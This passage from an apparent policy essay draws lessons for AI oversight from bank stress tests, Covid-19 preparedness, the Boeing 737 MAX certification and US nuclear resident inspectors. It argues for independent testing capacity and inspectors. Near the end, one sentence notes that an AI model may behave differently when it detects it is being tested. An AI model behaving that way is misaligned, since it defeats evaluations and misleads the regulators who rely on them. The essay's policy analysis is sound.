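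A government that tests AI models has a similar problem with publishing bad news. Officials who found a serious flaw in a model that hospitals and banks relied on would be much more willing to disclose it if customers could switch to something else.

The tests' effect is easy to overstate. Most of the regulators and bankers GAO interviewed thought that publishing the results had restored confidence, but they were judging their own work. Share prices had begun to recover on 9 March, two months before the results came out, and the Federal Reserve was also buying bonds on a huge scale. Before the crisis, the same agencies had plenty of skilled examiners and the authority to ask every large bank how it would cope with a severe recession, but they did not do so thoroughly until 2009.

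### Britain's plans for the wrong pandemic

Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials had not planned for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was about influenza.

The UK's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic published its first report on 18 July 2024. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, said the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). The report criticised officials for planning only for influenza and neglecting other pathogens such as coronaviruses (The Independent, *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*).

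Before Covid-19, Britain had some of the world's best epidemiologists, and in February 2016 its officials had held an exercise on MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked the United States first in the world and Britain second, but both countries then handled the pandemic badly. Such an index mostly counts a country's laws, laboratories and plans, and can't easily measure whether they will work together under pressure. Anyone who judges an AI testing body from public documents will face the same difficulty.

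In the UK's response to Covid-19, a lack of testing capacity was a bigger problem than a lack of legal authority. Ministers already had wide powers over infectious disease under a 1984 law, and Parliament passed an emergency act within a week in March 2020. The government's scientists had a working test by the end of January, but too few laboratories could run it. On 12 March the government stopped testing people with symptoms in the community. Because the country had planned for a single disease, it had no way to test and trace on a large scale, and even skilled scientists could not create one in a few weeks.

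The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended simpler structures, a single independent statutory body for preparedness, and a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Three years would be much too long for AI, because at METR's latest rate, time horizons would double ten times between exercises.

The inquiry also argued that preparing costs far less than failing to prepare, as VaccineNation reports. That is surely true of Covid-19, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on a danger that may never arrive. Nobody can predict an AI catastrophe as flatly as Hallett predicted another pandemic in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024).

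### The Vaccine Taskforce and the faulty American tests

Britain did much better with vaccines. The government set up a Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. In May, Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent decades investing in new drugs, became its chair, reporting directly to the prime minister. Nobody knew which vaccine would work, or whether any would, so by the end of the year the taskforce had arranged to buy about 357 million doses of seven vaccines, based on four different technologies.

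The medicines regulator reviewed trial data as they arrived instead of waiting for a finished application. It authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and the first patient received a dose six days later. Three of the seven vaccines supplied nearly all of Britain's doses. Much of the money spent on the other four was wasted in hindsight, but it insured against the failure of the successful ones. Having several options was valuable because the taskforce had the authority and money to use whichever worked.

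The taskforce, a small team of outsiders, became effective within months, even faster than AISI. But it relied on capacity that already existed. Oxford scientists had worked on a vaccine against MERS, the regulator had expert staff, and a 2012 regulation let it temporarily authorise unlicensed medicines in an emergency. Ministers were also willing to sign contracts worth billions of pounds, with large advance payments that they couldn't recover if a vaccine failed. An AI taskforce with similar money could probably hire quickly too. It would find it harder to improvise an experienced regulator or a legal right of access to models.

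The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a highly respected US public health agency, got its first coronavirus test wrong. It designed the test in January 2020, and the Food and Drug Administration authorised it on 4 February. The CDC sent kits to public laboratories around the country, and within days many laboratories were getting positive results from samples that contained no virus. The kits had a design flaw, and the CDC had probably also contaminated some of the material in its own laboratory. The health department's inspector general later blamed weak internal controls.

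The rules then made the mistake worse. In normal times the FDA left hospital and university laboratories largely free to use their own tests, but once the government declared an emergency, the laboratories needed the agency's authorisation to use them. On 26 February the FDA let public laboratories use the kits without the faulty component. Three days later it let qualified laboratories use their own tests before it had finished reviewing them. By then South Korea, which had brought in private test-makers in January, had tested tens of thousands of people. The United States, with more than six times the population, had tested far fewer.

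The CDC had skilled staff, but it was almost the only supplier of tests, so an error in one laboratory disrupted testing across the country. Governments could repeat this mistake with AI if they rely on a single secret benchmark or a single team to decide which models are dangerous. A second testing body would provide a backup if the first made a mistake, though it may look like duplication until then.

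### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had detailed rules and full legal power to refuse to certify an aircraft. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor sent wrong readings to MCAS, the flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

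The official investigations help explain why FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency but are paid by the company. The FAA has relied on this arrangement for more than 50 years, and other countries have similar ones.

The FAA had delegated 79 of 91 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016, up from 28 of 87 in 2013, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee. The added tasks included reviewing safety documents about MCAS, which the agency had at first kept for itself. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. Around 1,500 Boeing employees worked on the agency's behalf, or more than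 60 for each FAA engineer. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of such employees said they had felt undue pressure.

Delegation can't be the whole explanation. It was already common from 2010 to 2018, when American airlines carried billions of passengers and only one died in an accident. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that certifying the 737 MAX as a new aircraft, instead of a new version of an old one, would not have made it safer. House staff, in their report, and a Boeing engineer who worked on the aircraft disagree. The House staff have the better argument, since a fresh review would have given engineers a reason to ask how MCAS interacted with the plane's other systems. But the same overstretched office might have missed the problem in a fresh review too.

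The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification procedure. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The aircraft was unsafe even though it complied with the rules, much as the banks in 2008 frightened investors even though they met their capital requirements.

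More knowledge didn't lead to immediate action either. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. The agency had already warned pilots and told them how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than most other countries. By then the FAA had the evidence and the power to ground the aircraft, but grounding a best-selling aircraft based on an estimate would have been very expensive if the estimate had been wrong.

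Repairing an overstretched regulator takes a long time. Two of the 14 recommendations that the DOT Office of Inspector General made to the FAA in 2021 remain open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to older aircraft models. The office's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories was not effective either.

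The FAA has since found a better way to decide how far to trust Boeing. From September 2025, the agency and Boeing issued the final safety certificates for some newly built aircraft in alternating weeks. After both found similar production quality over eight months, the FAA (2026) announced in July that Boeing could issue these certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. A government could test licensed AI auditors similarly, by repeating some of their work and comparing the findings. It would learn more slowly than the FAA, because AI developers release only a handful of frontier models a year, while Boeing builds hundreds of aircraft.

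### Investigators who cannot regulate

The United States keeps accident investigation separate from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds out why accidents happen and recommends changes, but it can't ground an aircraft, fine an airline or write a rule.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, and within about a month the NTSB had published a preliminary report showing that four bolts were missing. Its final conclusions came in June 2025. Boeing workers had opened the panel in September 2023 to repair rivets and had not recorded it, so no inspector checked the panel after it was closed. NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025)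 blames Boeing for failing to train and supervise its workers, and criticises the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix problems that were "repetitive and systemic".

A regulator would find it hard to write that about itself. The NTSB can write it about a regulator because the board has been fully independent of the Transportation Department since 1975 and has no aircraft certification decisions of its own to defend.

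The NTSB is an imperfect model for AISI because it has legal powers that AISI lacks. The NTSB can demand records, question witnesses under oath and take possession of wreckage. The Transportation Department must answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any it rejects. The three researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face had to agree with OpenAI beforehand on what they would not examine, a condition no airline could impose on the NTSB.

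The board's pace suits aviation better than AI. It took almost 18 months to reach its final conclusions about the door plug. Its early report would be more useful to copy, because engineers could start checking bolts long before anyone had settled who was to blame. The board's independence is also less secure than it was. President Trump dismissed one of its members in May 2025, and the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission will make such dismissals harder to challenge.

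### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

Until 1975 one American agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress then split the agency and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC was four years old when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979.

Engineers understood the physics of a reactor well but knew much less about how small equipment faults and human mistakes could combine. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the industry and its regulator had come to equate following the rules with being safe.

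The NRC responded partly by expanding a recent programme of resident inspectors, so that at least two would work full time at each plant. They live nearby and can go wherever the plant's own employees can. Managers aren't allowed to warn staff that an inspector is on the way. The NRC normally moves inspectors after seven years at most, to stop them from growing too close to the people they watch. The commission can shut down a reactor or fine its owner, though an individual inspector can't order a shutdown.

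Of these examples, this one comes closest to combining capacity and rules. An inspector who is at a plant every day learns what normal looks like and can notice small changes that a yearly inspection would miss. The rules give the plant's operator a reason to listen. Inspectors inside AI companies could do similar work. One might have asked about the irregular activity that OpenAI saw in May 2026, two months before the company understood it, though the inspector might have been as puzzled as the company's staff.

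Keeping inspectors on site every day has also failed. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier valve problem, discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding in the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years. The NRC's staff had also suspected cracks at plants of this type, and in late 2001 they drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. As with the 737 MAX, officials had the power to act on a warning but delayed because of the expense.

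Other critics complain that nuclear regulation has been far too strict. After 1979 the NRC changed many requirements while reactors were under construction, and builders had to tear out finished work and redo it. Construction of Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee began in 1973, and the reactor opened in 1996. More recently, NuScale spent about $500 million and two million hours of work preparing a small reactor design for certification. Critics also object to the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, because a company with enough money could always reduce them further. If these costs led utilities to burn coal instead, the air pollution may have killed many more people than the rules saved.

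That serious charge is probably right in part, but costs were rising steeply before Three Mile Island, and high interest rates and poor management also contributed. Two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice their original budget. Their builders had started before the design was finished, and the main supplier went bankrupt during construction. South Korea, which has its own regulator, built reactors much more cheaply, mostly by repeating the same designs. In 2012, however, it emerged that suppliers there had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

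Detailed requirements that changed halfway through construction were very expensive, whereas two inspectors cost very little compared with a reactor. The American nuclear experience is therefore a much better argument against imposing new design rules on AI companies mid-project than against placing technical staff inside them.

### The four cases compared

| | Bank stress tests | Covid-19 | Boeing 737 MAX | US nuclear plants |
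|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What was uncertain** | The size of future losses | Which disease would come, how it would spread and which vaccines would work | How new software would behave when a sensor failed | How equipment faults and human errors would combine |
| **Rules** | Capital minimums, which all 19 banks met | Broad health powers, and a way to authorise medicines temporarily | Detailed certification rules, which the aircraft met | Detailed rules that often changed |
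| **The state's skill** | More than 150 specialists | Strong science but narrow planning in Britain; a faulty first test in the US | Too few engineers for the work | Inspectors at every plant |
| **Legal authority and money** | Access to records, power over banks' plans and a promise of public capital | Emergency powers and billions for vaccines | Power to refuse or ground aircraft, but a small oversight office | Power to fine and shut down plants, with fees from the industry |
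| **What most limited the result** | Comparable information before the test, and capital after it | Plans for one disease, and too little testing | Understanding of MCAS, then reluctance to ground the fleet | Lessons not shared before 1979, and reluctance to shut a plant in 2001 |

Government bodies had strong legal authority in all four cases, so the table offers little evidence of what skilled bodies without it, such as AISI and CAISI, can achieve. The NTSB comes closest to their position, but even it has a legal right to evidence.

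Officials were also slowest to use their authority. The FAA and the NRC each had a written warning and hesitated to act on it because of the cost. A government that gives an AI regulator the power to pause a model should expect the same hesitation, especially if the model earns billions of dollars or the government also uses it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of these hazards were familiar. Banks had failed and aircraft had crashed before, and engineers could list most of the ways a reactor might overheat. The Federal Reserve could compare its worst scenario with loan losses going back to 1921. An AI regulator has no such record, so it can't tell from experience whether its worst scenario is severe enough.

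The technology also changed slowly. Regulators certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX was still legally a version of it half a century later. A resident inspector can spend seven years learning one reactor, which will change little in that time, while an inspector at an AI company would have to learn a new model every few months. Covid-19 is a closer comparison to AI because officials had little experience of the virus and had to act within weeks. It is also the case in which ordinary planning did worst and a well-funded, improvised effort did best.

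AI is also harder to control. The FAA can ground every aircraft of a given type, but no regulator can recall an open model. Testing is less dependable too, because an AI model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

These cases are also mostly American or British and well documented, and each became famous because something went badly wrong or unusually well. They can show how capacity helps or fails, but not how often it succeeds. Public inquiries seldom examine an agency that prevents a disaster, or one that wastes its budget for decades on a danger that never comes. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to choose a set of agencies before knowing how they turned out, from those that governments built to deal with uncertain dangers, and count how many succeeded.
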